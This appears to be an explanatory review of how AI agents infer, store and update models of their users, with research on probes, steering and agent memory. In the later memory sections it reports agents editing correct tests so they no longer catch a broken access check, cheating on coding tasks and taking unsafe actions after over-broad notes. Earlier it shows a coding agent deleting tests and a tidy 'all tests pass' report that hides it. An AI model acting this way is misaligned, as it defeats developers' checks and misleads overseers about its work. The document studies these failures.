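# How AI agents model the people they work with, and how people model them in return

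## What an agent's model of a person is, and why it runs both ways

An AI agent is an AI system, now usually a language model, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file search or a calendar, and acting on the results. To work for a person, it needs some representation of what they prefer, what they are asking for, and how they are likely to react. Researchers call this a user model. It may be a page of notes that the person can open and correct, or it may exist only implicitly in the network's internal state. The person also forms a model of the agent and words their instructions to suit it. Since the agent learns about the person largely from those instructions, each model affects the other.

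A developer might ask a coding agent to "clean up the failing tests before Friday". Tests are short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. A test can fail because the program has a fault, or because the test checks for behaviour that nobody wants any more. The developer may therefore want the agent to repair the code so that the tests pass, or to delete the tests that no longer apply. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives repair a prior probability of 0.7 and deletion 0.3, before looking at this developer's files or past requests. If it deletes the tests when the developer wanted repair, the fault stays in the program and the tests that revealed it are gone. Repairing the code when the developer wanted deletion wastes effort and may bring back behaviour that the team dropped on purpose.

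A person's intent is what they want a particular request to achieve, and a request that fits several intents is underspecified. A preference is a ranking of outcomes or ways of working that outlasts the request. The developer may, for example, prefer small changes to sweeping ones in every project. "Before Friday" is a temporary constraint rather than an intent or a preference, and an agent that stored it as a lasting preference for speed would misjudge the developer for months. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, where a personal assistant organising someone's busy week must work out which demands will still hold the following week.

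Underspecified requests troubled designers long before language models existed. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) opens with a library visitor who is interested in China and asks for some books. The visitor might be a child who has just watched a television programme, a student with a term paper to write, a tourist or a scholar, and the librarian cannot recommend books sensibly without a rough idea of who is asking.

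### Recording, inferring, predicting

The agent uses its user model to record preferences, for instance that this developer likes small changes. It also uses the model to infer intent, here whether the developer wants repair or deletion. It often does this by inverse planning, which means asking which goal would make the person's words and actions sensible. Finally, it uses the model to predict responses, such as whether the developer would approve a change that removes a dozen tests, object to it, or accept it without reading it.

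*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some part of the interaction history and predicts some property of interest, such as the other agent's next action, current goal or general type. This abstract definition covers all of these jobs, but they still need separate treatment because they draw on different evidence and fail separately. Rich had already distinguished short-term knowledge, such as the user's current goal, from long-term knowledge, such as the user's level of expertise, and expected the two to need different techniques. A system can also identify what someone knows and still fail to predict what that person will do. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 test by Gu and colleagues in which the language model GPT-4 answered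 about 90 per cent of questions about mental states correctly, but only about 50 per cent when it had to predict behaviour. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the figures are dated.

The subject draws on three earlier lines of research. In human-computer interaction, Rich's program Grundy recommended novels by guessing a reader's traits from stereotypes, and it stored each guess with a confidence rating and the reasons for it. Kass and Finin's *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* later classified the kinds of information about a user that a conversational system might need. The phrase "theory of mind" comes from psychology. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and others, and they called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them yields predictions. They showed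 a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, and in 21 of 24 trials she chose the photograph that showed the solution. Research on agents that model other agents began in game theory, where Albrecht and Stone cite "fictitious play" (1951), a method in which each player expects the opponent to keep choosing moves in the same proportions as before. Programs that recognised a person's plan followed from the late 1970s, and by the early 1990s researchers had formulated recursive reasoning of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe".

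### First-order and second-order models

A first-order model represents the person. A calendar assistant needs only this kind of model to learn that someone often declines meetings before ten and to propose eleven instead.

A second-order model also represents what the person believes about the agent. *Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) gives the example of a viewer who clicks "like" on a video partly because they enjoyed it and partly to influence what the service recommends next. A recommender with a first-order model treats the click only as a sign of taste. To interpret the click correctly, the system has to represent the viewer's belief that clicks change the recommendations.

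The same article ranks user models by how much reasoning they attribute to the person. At level 0 the person has no goal and only reacts, which is how most recommender systems treat their users. At level 1 the person pursues a goal but does not think of the assistant as having one. At level 2 the person understands that the assistant has a goal too, and at level 3 the person also expects the assistant to interpret their actions as steps towards a goal. From level 2 up, the model is second-order because it includes the person's view of the assistant. Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes what a good assistant does. In the article's example of drug design, a level 1 assistant proposes the change to a molecule that best serves the chemist's goal, but the chemist may reject it because they can't see its purpose. A level 2 assistant allows for that and displays the molecule in a way that shows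 the chemist why the change helps.

A little experimental evidence suggests that the extra order helps. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) had ten people play a version of Twenty Questions, in which the player picked a target word and the program searched for it by asking whether other words were relevant. One version of the program treated the answers as coming from a fixed profile of relevance, while the other treated the player as having a model of the program and choosing answers to steer it. Over 20 target words per player, people did better with the version that allowed for steering, and the difference became statistically significant after 12 questions. Ten players and a yes-or-no word game are weak evidence for claims about office work, but the experiment does isolate the mechanism, because players saw the same kind of question in both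 conditions and only the program's assumption about them differed.

Nesting can continue, to what the agent believes the person believes about the agent's beliefs. Formal models of this include assistance games, in which the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows at the start. Premack and Woodruff put the limit of what people can comfortably follow at about four steps.

### The loop

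Once an agent and a person model each other, the evidence the agent collects about the person depends partly on how the agent behaved earlier.

1. The agent acts on its user model. It takes the developer to want repairs, fixes most of the code, and deletes three tests for an export feature that looks abandoned.
2. The developer sees this and revises their picture of the agent. They conclude that it deletes whatever it cannot make pass.
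3. The developer changes how they instruct and supervise. The next request ends with "and don't delete anything", and they now read every change line by line.
4. The agent treats the new wording as evidence about the developer. It adds a note to its user model: this person wants every test kept.

The note is wrong. The developer is glad to be rid of obsolete tests, and changed the wording because they distrusted the agent. Obsolete tests now pile up, and the agent seems unable to tell a useful test from a useless one, which lowers the developer's opinion of it further. Both sides responded reasonably to what they saw. An agent with only a first-order model will struggle to avoid this mistake, because it has to explain every instruction by something the person wants. An agent with a second-order model can also consider that the person gave the instruction because of what they believe the agent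 does.

Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, describe the cycle in three stages: the AI interprets the user, the user recognises that interpretation from the AI's response, and the AI revises it after the user's feedback. They add that the AI should tell the user about the revision. If the coding agent had written "I will keep all tests from now on, including those for abandoned features", the developer would have had a chance to object. Wang and Goel also note that people give simpler commands to a chatbot they think cannot follow complex language, and that a chatbot gives simpler answers when it takes the user's needs to be simple. Together, these habits could sustain a low opinion of the chatbot that no one has tested.

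The loop can also correct errors. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes effective collaborators who respond to an AI's mistake by asking what information it lacked and updating their picture of the system. A developer who reasoned like this would tell the agent that the export feature is on hold, and the agent would learn that fact instead of inferring a preference the developer doesn't have. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024) write that changes in an agent's behaviour affect people's inferences and decisions, and vice versa.

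An agent can allow for a person's picture of it only if that picture shows in something the agent can observe. Wang and Goel report a ten-week study of an online class of about 376 students, in which an AI teaching assistant answered questions about course logistics. Every two weeks the researchers asked the students how humanlike, intelligent and likeable they found the assistant, and they compared the ratings with the wording of the students' questions. Ratings tended to be lower when the questions were wordier and higher when they were more readable, more positive and more varied. The regressions predicted the perceptions of the student community as a whole, so they don't show whether an agent could infer one developer's opinion of it from a handful of requests.

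### What researchers call it

In reciprocal modelling, an agent and a person each model the other, and each one's model affects the behaviour the other learns from. Researchers use several terms for this. Wang and Goel call it mutual theory of mind, a phrase several later groups have adopted. "Mutual modelling" is an older term, which *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling* (2016) traces to Dillenbourg's work on students who learn together with computers. Researchers on robots and human-AI teams often write of co-adaptation or mutual adaptation, as *NestRL* (2026) does. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on repair once the two models have diverged enough to harm the task. *Socioduality* (2026) compares several of these related ideas and notes that reciprocal updating may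 end in alignment but may equally produce divergence, stagnation or escalation, which the friendlier terms obscure.

The choice of name matters because the definitions have different requirements. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) requires that the person understand what the AI knows about them, that the AI represent the person's model of it, and that both be able to update their models. Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, agree that first-order models are not enough and add that each side's model must be explicit and that the other side must be able to see and change it. A coding agent whose notes the developer can edit meets half of that condition, but to meet the other half, the developer would have to write down what they think of the agent.

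Researchers disagree about whether "theory of mind" describes what the machine does. Yin and colleagues argue that the symmetry between people and AI is misleading, since people attribute mental states to the AI while the AI builds statistical models of human behaviour. Premack and Woodruff faced a similar problem with the chimpanzee Sarah, whose correct choices could be explained equally well by familiarity with such scenes or by an understanding of the actor's purpose. Someone building an agent doesn't have to settle the dispute, because a user model is useful if it predicts the user well enough to improve the agent's decisions.

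The ways people and agents model each other do not simply mirror one another. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two directions separately, using 23,400 conversations in which language models played both user and assistant. The researchers labelled each message for whether its speaker treated themselves or the other party as having mental states. About 34 per cent of user messages treated the assistant as having a mind, often by asking for its opinion. When the assistant was instructed to be sycophantic, meaning to put the user's comfort first and go along with them, it presented itself as having a mind far more often, but the users' attributions to it did not change. The 34 per cent is not an estimate for real people. The users were simulated, and giving them an anxious attachment style raised attribution by 2 to 24 percentage points, depending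 on which language model played the user.

### Where current agents fall short

According to *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), language-model agents in many current collaborations respond to instructions but do not actively infer what their partner intends or how the partner's state of mind is changing. Mirsky and colleagues group the failures into five problems in their November 2026 report, which is part of a wider report from the research community on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Their report sets out research priorities and contains no new experiments, but each problem is easy to find in the developer's request.

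Agents have an uncertain understanding of people. An agent can give a plausible account of what the developer wants, then fail to follow it or to revise it when new evidence arrives. Agents also judge poorly what they may do without asking. Permission to clean up tests may or may not include permission to delete them, and an agent that asks for approval at every file soon stops being useful. Different kinds of disagreement are handled the same way, so a dispute over whether anyone still uses the export feature, which somebody could look up, is treated like a dispute over whether the feature deserves support, which depends on priorities. People also rely on agents too much or too little, partly because a language model can sound confident regardless of its competence. Finally, people and agents have little support for adapting to each other. An agent may finish Friday's task but keep a false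 note about the developer and carry it into the next task.

Mirsky and colleagues propose combining language models with explicit partner models. The language model suggests interpretations of the person, and a structured record keeps the evidence and uncertainty behind each one. Such a record is needed because, as their central warning puts it, "fluent interaction alone does not establish shared understanding". For example, the coding agent might report, in clear and courteous English, that all the tests now pass. This would be true whether the agent repaired the code or deleted every test that failed. If the developer assumes the code was repaired and thanks the agent, nothing in the exchange reveals which happened.

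## Finding out what the language model already assumes about the person

A language model makes assumptions about its user even when no one has written a profile. A request to "clean up the failing tests before Friday" hints at the writer's job, experience and mood, and the model's reply can depend on those hints. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post from 2024, describes how GPT-3.5 inferred the demographics of essay writers from their text alone. Researchers call such inferences the model's beliefs about its user. In this sense, a model "believes" that someone is a novice if its answers consistently suit a novice, whether or not the model has a mind.

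Coding agents often have information about the user beyond the request itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, places the user's account email address in the model's context. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, addresses and occupations of 280 people and compared its behaviour towards them with its behaviour towards ordinary members of the public. With prominent people in AI, Claude reported on average 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would. The drop was 5 points for the researcher who leads the training of Claude's character. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller drops, and the email address alone produced a similar pattern.

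The average effects are small, but they are hard to notice. Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was only 118 times in 14,066 trials. Zhong and colleagues also compared 24 models from six families and found that most reported lower confidence to the same researcher. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. A developer who reads an agent's explanations would therefore miss most of these assumptions. Finding them requires carefully comparing the agent's behaviour or looking inside the network.

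### Probes, and how much the words give away

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. To build a probe for age, for example, researchers collect conversations with users whose ages they know, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the age groups. If the probe also predicts age in conversations that were not used to fit it, the activations contain information about age.

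Steering changes a model's belief by editing its activations. Researchers compute a direction from one value to another, for instance by subtracting the average activations for novices from those for experts. They add that direction to the activations while the model is running, without changing the text of the conversation, and see whether the model's answers change.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used both techniques in a dashboard that showed users what a chatbot assumed about them and let them change those assumptions. The chatbot was Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat simulated users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and linear probes identified those attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy.

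The simulated users' wording may have given them away, so such scores may be weaker evidence of an internal user model than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this in October by training a classifier on the same conversations without any language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short runs of letters.

| Attribute | Published probe | Word and letter frequencies | The same, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's | Guessing the commonest class |
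|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | no data | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Every one of these probes scored within the margin of error of the frequency classifier. Garg calls the classifier's score the floor and the best achievable score the ceiling, and measures a probe by the share of the gap that it covers:

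(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, the probe covers about a quarter of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. For education, it scores below the floor. The whole gap is between 0.02 and 0.08, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little. The floor partly reflects the style of the model that played the user, so it fell when the training and test conversations came from different models.

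The re-analysis shows that a probe's high accuracy is not enough to establish that the language model has an internal user model. Llama-2-Chat may still have one, because a probe would score just as highly if the network had worked out the user's age. Garg also did not test steering, so Chen and colleagues' evidence from changing the activations still stands. Some probes do beat the frequency classifier under the same method. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish-English translations, scored 0.97, while the frequency classifier scored 0.49.

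### Changing a belief while the conversation stays the same

Word frequencies cannot explain a change in the model's answers if the words do not change. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that learns to read beliefs and write them back.

The researchers first measure the model's assumptions about the user. They show it a conversation, ask a multiple-choice question about the user, and record the probability it gives each option. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results. The questions cover 13 attributes. Some are demographic, such as gender, continent and income, while others matter more for shared work, such as trust in AI, tolerance for errors and emotional state.

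Two copies of the model then take part in training. Both are frozen, which means that their own parameters never change. One copy, the teacher, processes the conversation. A matrix *A*, the read map, compresses the teacher's activations *h* at one layer into a user vector of 128 numbers:

*v* = *Ah*

The other copy, the student, receives the question about the user but never the conversation. A second matrix *B*, the write map, adds the user vector to the student's activations *s*:

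*s′* = *s* + *Bv*

Training adjusts only *A* and *B* to make the student's answers match the recorded belief. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum over the options of *b* log(*b*/*b̂*), where *b* is the recorded probability and *b̂* is the student's. If the recorded belief gives 0.8 to "low tolerance for errors" and 0.2 to "high", while the student gives each 0.5, the loss is about 0.19. It falls to zero when the two agree. Anything the student learns about the person has to pass through those 128 numbers.

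The training and test data came from about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 were real chats, and 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which the researchers added because few users in ordinary chats are hostile or deceptive.

To test the write map, Holmov and colleagues computed a direction between two values of an attribute, added it through *B*, and asked the multiple-choice questions again. On Llama-3.1-8B this flipped 78 per cent of the targeted beliefs, compared with 21 per cent for steering the raw activations and 13 per cent for a random direction. The advantage was smaller on Qwen3-8B (51 per cent, compared with 38 and 27) and OLMo-3-7B (44 per cent, compared with 21 and 15). On Llama, the learned write map beat a random map of the same shape for 85 of the 86 pairs of values.

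Steering one belief on Llama also flipped, on average, 37 per cent of the beliefs about the other 12 attributes, a higher rate than raw steering achieved on its intended target. Some of this may be reasonable, since a model that lowers its estimate of someone's education might also lower its estimate of their income. But the directions for making the model see the user as more trusting of AI, more tolerant of errors, less hostile and better intentioned are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical). If the developer writes curtly because they distrust the agent's deletions, a model organised like this could also take them to be hostile.

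When a conversation reveals little about the user, the model assumes a default one. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors and decoded the result. In all three models, the default user was a middle-income, apolitical European man in a neutral mood with benign intent, though only the benign intent was decoded with high confidence. The average depends on the conversations in the data as well as the models, so a different set of conversations might produce a different default.

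The same experiments cast doubt on probes trained with artificial cues. Holmov and colleagues put statements such as "I don't have much money" in front of unrelated tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. On Llama, these probes had a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally) of 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better, scoring 0.72 on the explicit cues. The cues are not the only difference between the two datasets, because the correct answer is the stated attribute in the artificial examples and the model's own belief in the natural ones. Still, a probe that recognises users who say they are novices may well miss those who show it only through their questions.

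The steering results partly address Garg's objection. Because the text is fixed, these results show that the networks contain directions that control their answers about the user. The objection still applies to the reading results, because Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors rather than with a classifier based on the words.

The 78 per cent partly reflects how *B* was trained, because the training shaped it to change the same multiple-choice answers that are used to measure the model's beliefs. Changes in other behaviour are better evidence. The researchers give examples in which an edit changed the protagonist of a story or a film recommendation, and they found that changing the inferred intent affected how often Llama refused a fixed set of requests. The edits they tried on Llama ranged from about a sixth of the typical size of the activations to almost twice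 that size, and a large edit may put the network in a state that no real conversation would produce. All three models have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The causal test is therefore good evidence that small models contain an editable representation of the user, but it doesn't show how much of a large agent's ordinary behaviour depends on one.

### What the model's replies take for granted

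A language model's answers to direct questions about its user may differ from what it assumes while helping them. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the AI research organisation Transluce, therefore study replies to ordinary requests. They add a follow-up question to a conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the reply names an office in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user is in Japan. A second language model judges what each reply takes for granted, and the researchers call the average judgement the "revealed belief".

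Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to read such beliefs from activations. The decoder is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain English, a technique from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). It can take a question about any attribute, whereas an ordinary probe covers only the one it was built for. The training data covered 74 attributes, including details such as how often someone exercises, and the researchers held back another six for testing. They produced about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1 8B and 110,000 for the 70B version.

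On real conversations, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' true gender did. For inspecting an agent, agreement with the model's belief is a more useful measure than accuracy about the user, because a wrong assumption affects the reply as much as a right one.

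This test covered only one attribute in the smaller model, because most follow-up requests influenced the belief they were supposed to reveal. For example, when asked for a third-person story about the user, Llama almost always wrote about a woman. Anyone who inspects an agent by asking it questions faces the same problem.

The decoder could often identify a belief from the activations of one middle layer, but Choi and colleagues could change behaviour reliably only with a decoder that used all the layers. The decoder also predicted the effects of edits to individual circuits, although it had not been trained on such edits. In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), the activations first pass through a small set of active concepts, and the decoder answers from those. This version also identified user attributes accurately, and it revealed when a model had used a hint without reporting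 it.

### Representing an intent without acting on it

The agent's picture of the person can be right without affecting what the agent does. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair differed only in an opening clause that indicated which the sender wanted. Kwon wrote eight versions of that clause for each intent and tested the probe on versions not used to train it.

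This design deals with Garg's objection in advance. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.48, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 1.00 on all six models. In a harder version, the model had to infer the sender's unstated intent from context. For example, a birthday present for the sender's mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, and an item for a portfolio suggests that the sender wants scrutiny. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on this version, but the word-frequency classifier reached 0.65, so wording may account for part of the probe's score.

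In three of the six models, however, only 57 to 65 per cent of replies to people who wanted recognition left out unrequested feedback. Steering raised this to between 85 and 98 per cent. The other three models already left out such feedback in 82 to 93 per cent of replies, so they had less room to improve. These figures come from automated scoring. Three human raters who did not know which replies were steered found a similar gap between steered and unsteered replies in a sample from one model.

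Kwon also found that in Qwen2.5-3B the intent was fully readable at layer 24, but steering there hardly changed the replies. Steering at layer 28 raised the success rate from 65 to 100 per cent. Kwon acknowledges that the same pattern might hold for features that a model does act on, so the gap between layers alone does not prove that the model ignored the intent.

For the developer, this means a probe could show "repair" in the agent's activations while the agent deletes the tests. Kwon did not study coding agents, so it is unknown how often that happens. On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about the sender's intent raised the success rate to 93 per cent, almost as high as with steering. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it from 65 to 45 per cent, because the model offered even more help. If coding agents respond similarly, "fix the code and keep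 the tests" will work better than "think about what I need".

Steering is a poor substitute for a clear instruction. The edit that stopped unwanted criticism also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. In the two Qwen models that had shown the gap, requests for criticism received feedback about 80 per cent of the time before the edit and around 10 per cent after it. For a different pair of intents, wanting a difficulty heard or wanting it solved, steering did no better than random directions.

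The same gap can occur with user attributes. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a 2025 forum post, Llama-3.2-3B encoded the user's age group but was poor at stating it or adapting to it. Steering the model towards the correct age group improved both. The model is very small, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is in current agents.

### When training produces a partner model

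Nobody designed these language models to represent their users. Kwon's probe scored 0.99 on two models trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. Representing what people want apparently helps a network predict what they write, but it may not help an agent that learns from rewards without any human text.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studied partner modelling in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. The learning agent had a memory but no component for modelling others, and its reward depended only on the soup. Its partners were programs that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could not see those speeds, but it could decide which job its partner did.

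The agent learned to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners it had not met in training. At the start of a game, probes on its memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than chance, but the predictions improved as the game went on. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent's memory came to resemble its memory in games with the new kind of partner.

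This happened much less when the agent could not assign tasks to its partner. Without that ability, an agent trained with the full range of partners held less information about their speeds than one trained with a single partner. So besides meeting varied partners, the agent needed to be able to act on what it learned about them.

In another experiment, the agent could perceive only its own square and what it was carrying. It still averaged 9.4 soups per game with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.1 for an agent without memory. This result shows that the agent adapted, but the probes are more direct evidence of a partner model.

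Mon-Williams and colleagues used one game and artificial partners. They tested whether an agent knew its partner's abilities, but not whether it knew the partner's preferences or what the partner thought of it. If the result carries over to language-model agents, the choice of training tasks matters. An agent trained only with developers who want every failing test repaired gains nothing from working out what a particular developer wants, so it may not learn to check whether a developer would rather have obsolete tests deleted.

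## Recording preferences and keeping the record up to date

A language model may infer a lot about its user during a conversation, but it usually loses those inferences when the conversation ends. To remember next month that this developer likes small changes, the coding agent needs a lasting record. That record can be a prose profile, a set of entries with fixed fields, a utility function fitted to the person's choices, or a change to the model's weights.

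### Forms of record

A free-text profile is the easiest form for a person to check. Claude Code users can write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes on the patterns, corrections and preferences it comes across. Prose can also hold exceptions that a rigid format would lose, such as "small changes, except in prototypes". *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that such files collect old decisions, duplicated facts and guesses over time, which leaves them readable but less trustworthy. The guide also recommends separating approved instructions from the agent's own notes, because a guess can otherwise carry as much weight as the developer's decisions.

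Writing a profile also takes computation. *Reglos* (2026), which describes a personal memory agent, reports using about 50 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to write memory for 200 test personas, or roughly 250,000 each.

A structured entry separates what the agent concluded from the reasons for it. After the developer wrote "and don't delete anything", the coding agent could have stored this:

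| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Does not want tests deleted |
| Evidence | Added "and don't delete anything" just after the agent removed three export tests |
| Scope | This request; unclear for features the team has dropped |
| Confidence | Low |
| Date | 2 December 2026 |

The claim may be wrong, but the evidence field lets the developer, or the agent on a later reading, see that the instruction followed a deletion and may express distrust. A note saying only that "this person wants every test kept" would not show this. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that also keeps the evidence behind its conclusions. A model monitors the person's screen and writes timestamped descriptions of what they are doing. It periodically draws general conclusions about the person from these descriptions and links each conclusion to the descriptions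 that support it. When it revises a conclusion in light of new evidence, it also revises the links.

Training can instead build a preference into the network. Coco learns when to offer help by tracking whether the person accepts or dismisses its suggestions. It can turn those reactions into written rules in its prompt or use them to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. In a synthetic test with four personas, these methods raised macro-F1 from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48. In a week-long study with ten people, it rose from 0.199 to 0.515. These scores measure how well Coco timed its offers, so they don't show that its conclusions about people were accurate.

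Training an agent's weights may support skills that written notes cannot. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, cites an experiment in which training raised a small model's success on unfamiliar puzzles from about 18 to 62 per cent, though part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. But a developer cannot delete a single false belief directly from an adapter. Lorica considers external memory easier to inspect, correct and roll back, and for a record of one person's preferences, those advantages probably matter more than the added skills.

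### Fitting a utility function to choices

People state their preferences less often than they reveal them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, note that explicit preferences are informative but sparse, which is why many systems learn from how people judge alternative responses. A common way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a utility *u* and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability of choice:

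P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*A − *u*B)))

Suppose the coding agent offers a short report (A) and a long one (B) after each task, and the developer picks the short one eight times out of ten. Setting the probability of picking A to 0.8 gives exp(−(*u*A − *u*B)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the utility gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding the same amount to both utilities leaves the probability unchanged.

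The developer then picks the long report five times in a row. The fifteen choices now total eight short and seven long, so the gap shrinks to ln(8/7), or about 0.13. The model predicts a short report with probability 0.53, as if the developer had almost no preference. But if the developer still chose short reports 80 per cent of the time, the probability of five long ones in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A change of mind is much more likely, and a dated list of the choices would show it immediately.

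An agent can give old choices less weight. If each of the first ten counts as a quarter of a recent one, the totals become 2 short and 5.5 long, and the gap is ln(2/5.5), or about −1.01, which correctly favours long reports. But the same discount would also weaken preferences that have not changed. Relying on dates alone might also mislead the agent. If the five long reports were all for an auditor, the developer's taste has not changed, and the record needs to limit the preference for long reports to those written for an auditor.

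The utility function is compact and can express how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, which prose does badly. Fitting it takes little computation once the choices exist, but collecting them takes the person's time. It is also awkward to correct, because few developers could say whether a value of 1.39 is right. The choices are worth keeping beside the fitted number.

### Deciding what to write down

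To keep a record, an agent extracts preferences from what people say and do, stores them, retrieves them when they matter, updates them, and eventually forgets them. Extraction is difficult because the agent has to judge what will be useful before it knows what the person will ask next (Anthropic, *The components of agent memory*, 2026).

A common error is to record a one-off choice as a lasting preference. AAIF gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype, which does not show that they prefer the language in general. Temporary constraints can lead to a similar error. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell coding agents to "prioritize speed here" during a routine chore, then let the agents write notes. Of 575 notes, only 32 tied the request to that task. Depending on the model, between 77 and 99 per cent recorded speed as a standing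 goal. An agent that does this would very likely record a request to finish something "before Friday" as a lasting preference for speed.

The researchers also compared 599 notes with the instructions that had prompted them, using a five-level scale that ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. A judge rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

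Their experiment on test repair closely matches the developer's request. Claude models worked through ten sessions in which a test was out of date and updating it was the right repair. Many wrote notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave them 50 cases in which the test was correct and had caught a broken safeguard, such as an access check that gave an unknown role administrator's rights. The agents could not edit the faulty code, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem. In 82 per cent of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 3 per cent of runs without memory and 1 per cent of runs with a full transcript of the earlier sessions.

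The notes no longer included the condition that made the rule correct. Liang, Fisac and colleagues express this as a difference in scope. If a rule holds only in context *c*₀, an agent that follows a note that omits this context is wrong with probability P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the share of later situations *x* that differ from *c*₀. If three in ten of the developer's later requests call for deleting failing tests, the unqualified note "repair failing tests" is wrong three times in ten.

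Writing the scope into the note solves only part of the problem, because agents may still apply a correctly limited memory too broadly. When two Claude models were given only raw transcripts in which earlier users had waived confirmation for minor chores, their rate of unsafe actions in simulated high-stakes tasks rose from under 1 per cent to between 10 and 60 per cent. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so a developer cannot judge the danger just by reading the notes. The effect varies widely between models. On coding tasks that agents could pass only by violating the specification, notes from legitimate test repairs raised the rate of cheating from 29 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 18 to 19 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The tasks were simulations, and nearly all the models came from one company.

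An agent can also record a preference correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. If a developer writes "my manager wants every test kept", the agent should record this as the manager's preference. Otherwise it may keep obsolete tests in the developer's private projects, where the manager has no say. Storing each user's notes separately doesn't prevent this mistake, because the developer's messages contain other people's preferences. The entry needs to name both the person who holds the preference and the person who reported it.

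### Finding the right entry and using it

A stored preference is useless if the agent does not find it when it matters. Many systems search memory for entries that resemble the current request, but requests often do not mention the relevant preference. For example, "Clean up the failing tests" shares no words with "I like changes I can review in five minutes", although the preference should shape how the agent does the work. *Reglos* reports that this kind of search missed many preferences in old conversations.

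An agent can do worse with irrelevant material than with none. On validation questions, the *Reglos* agent scored 66.7 per cent without retrieved exchanges and 48.3 per cent with a retriever that had no special training. The complete system, with a trained retriever, scored 69.6 per cent.

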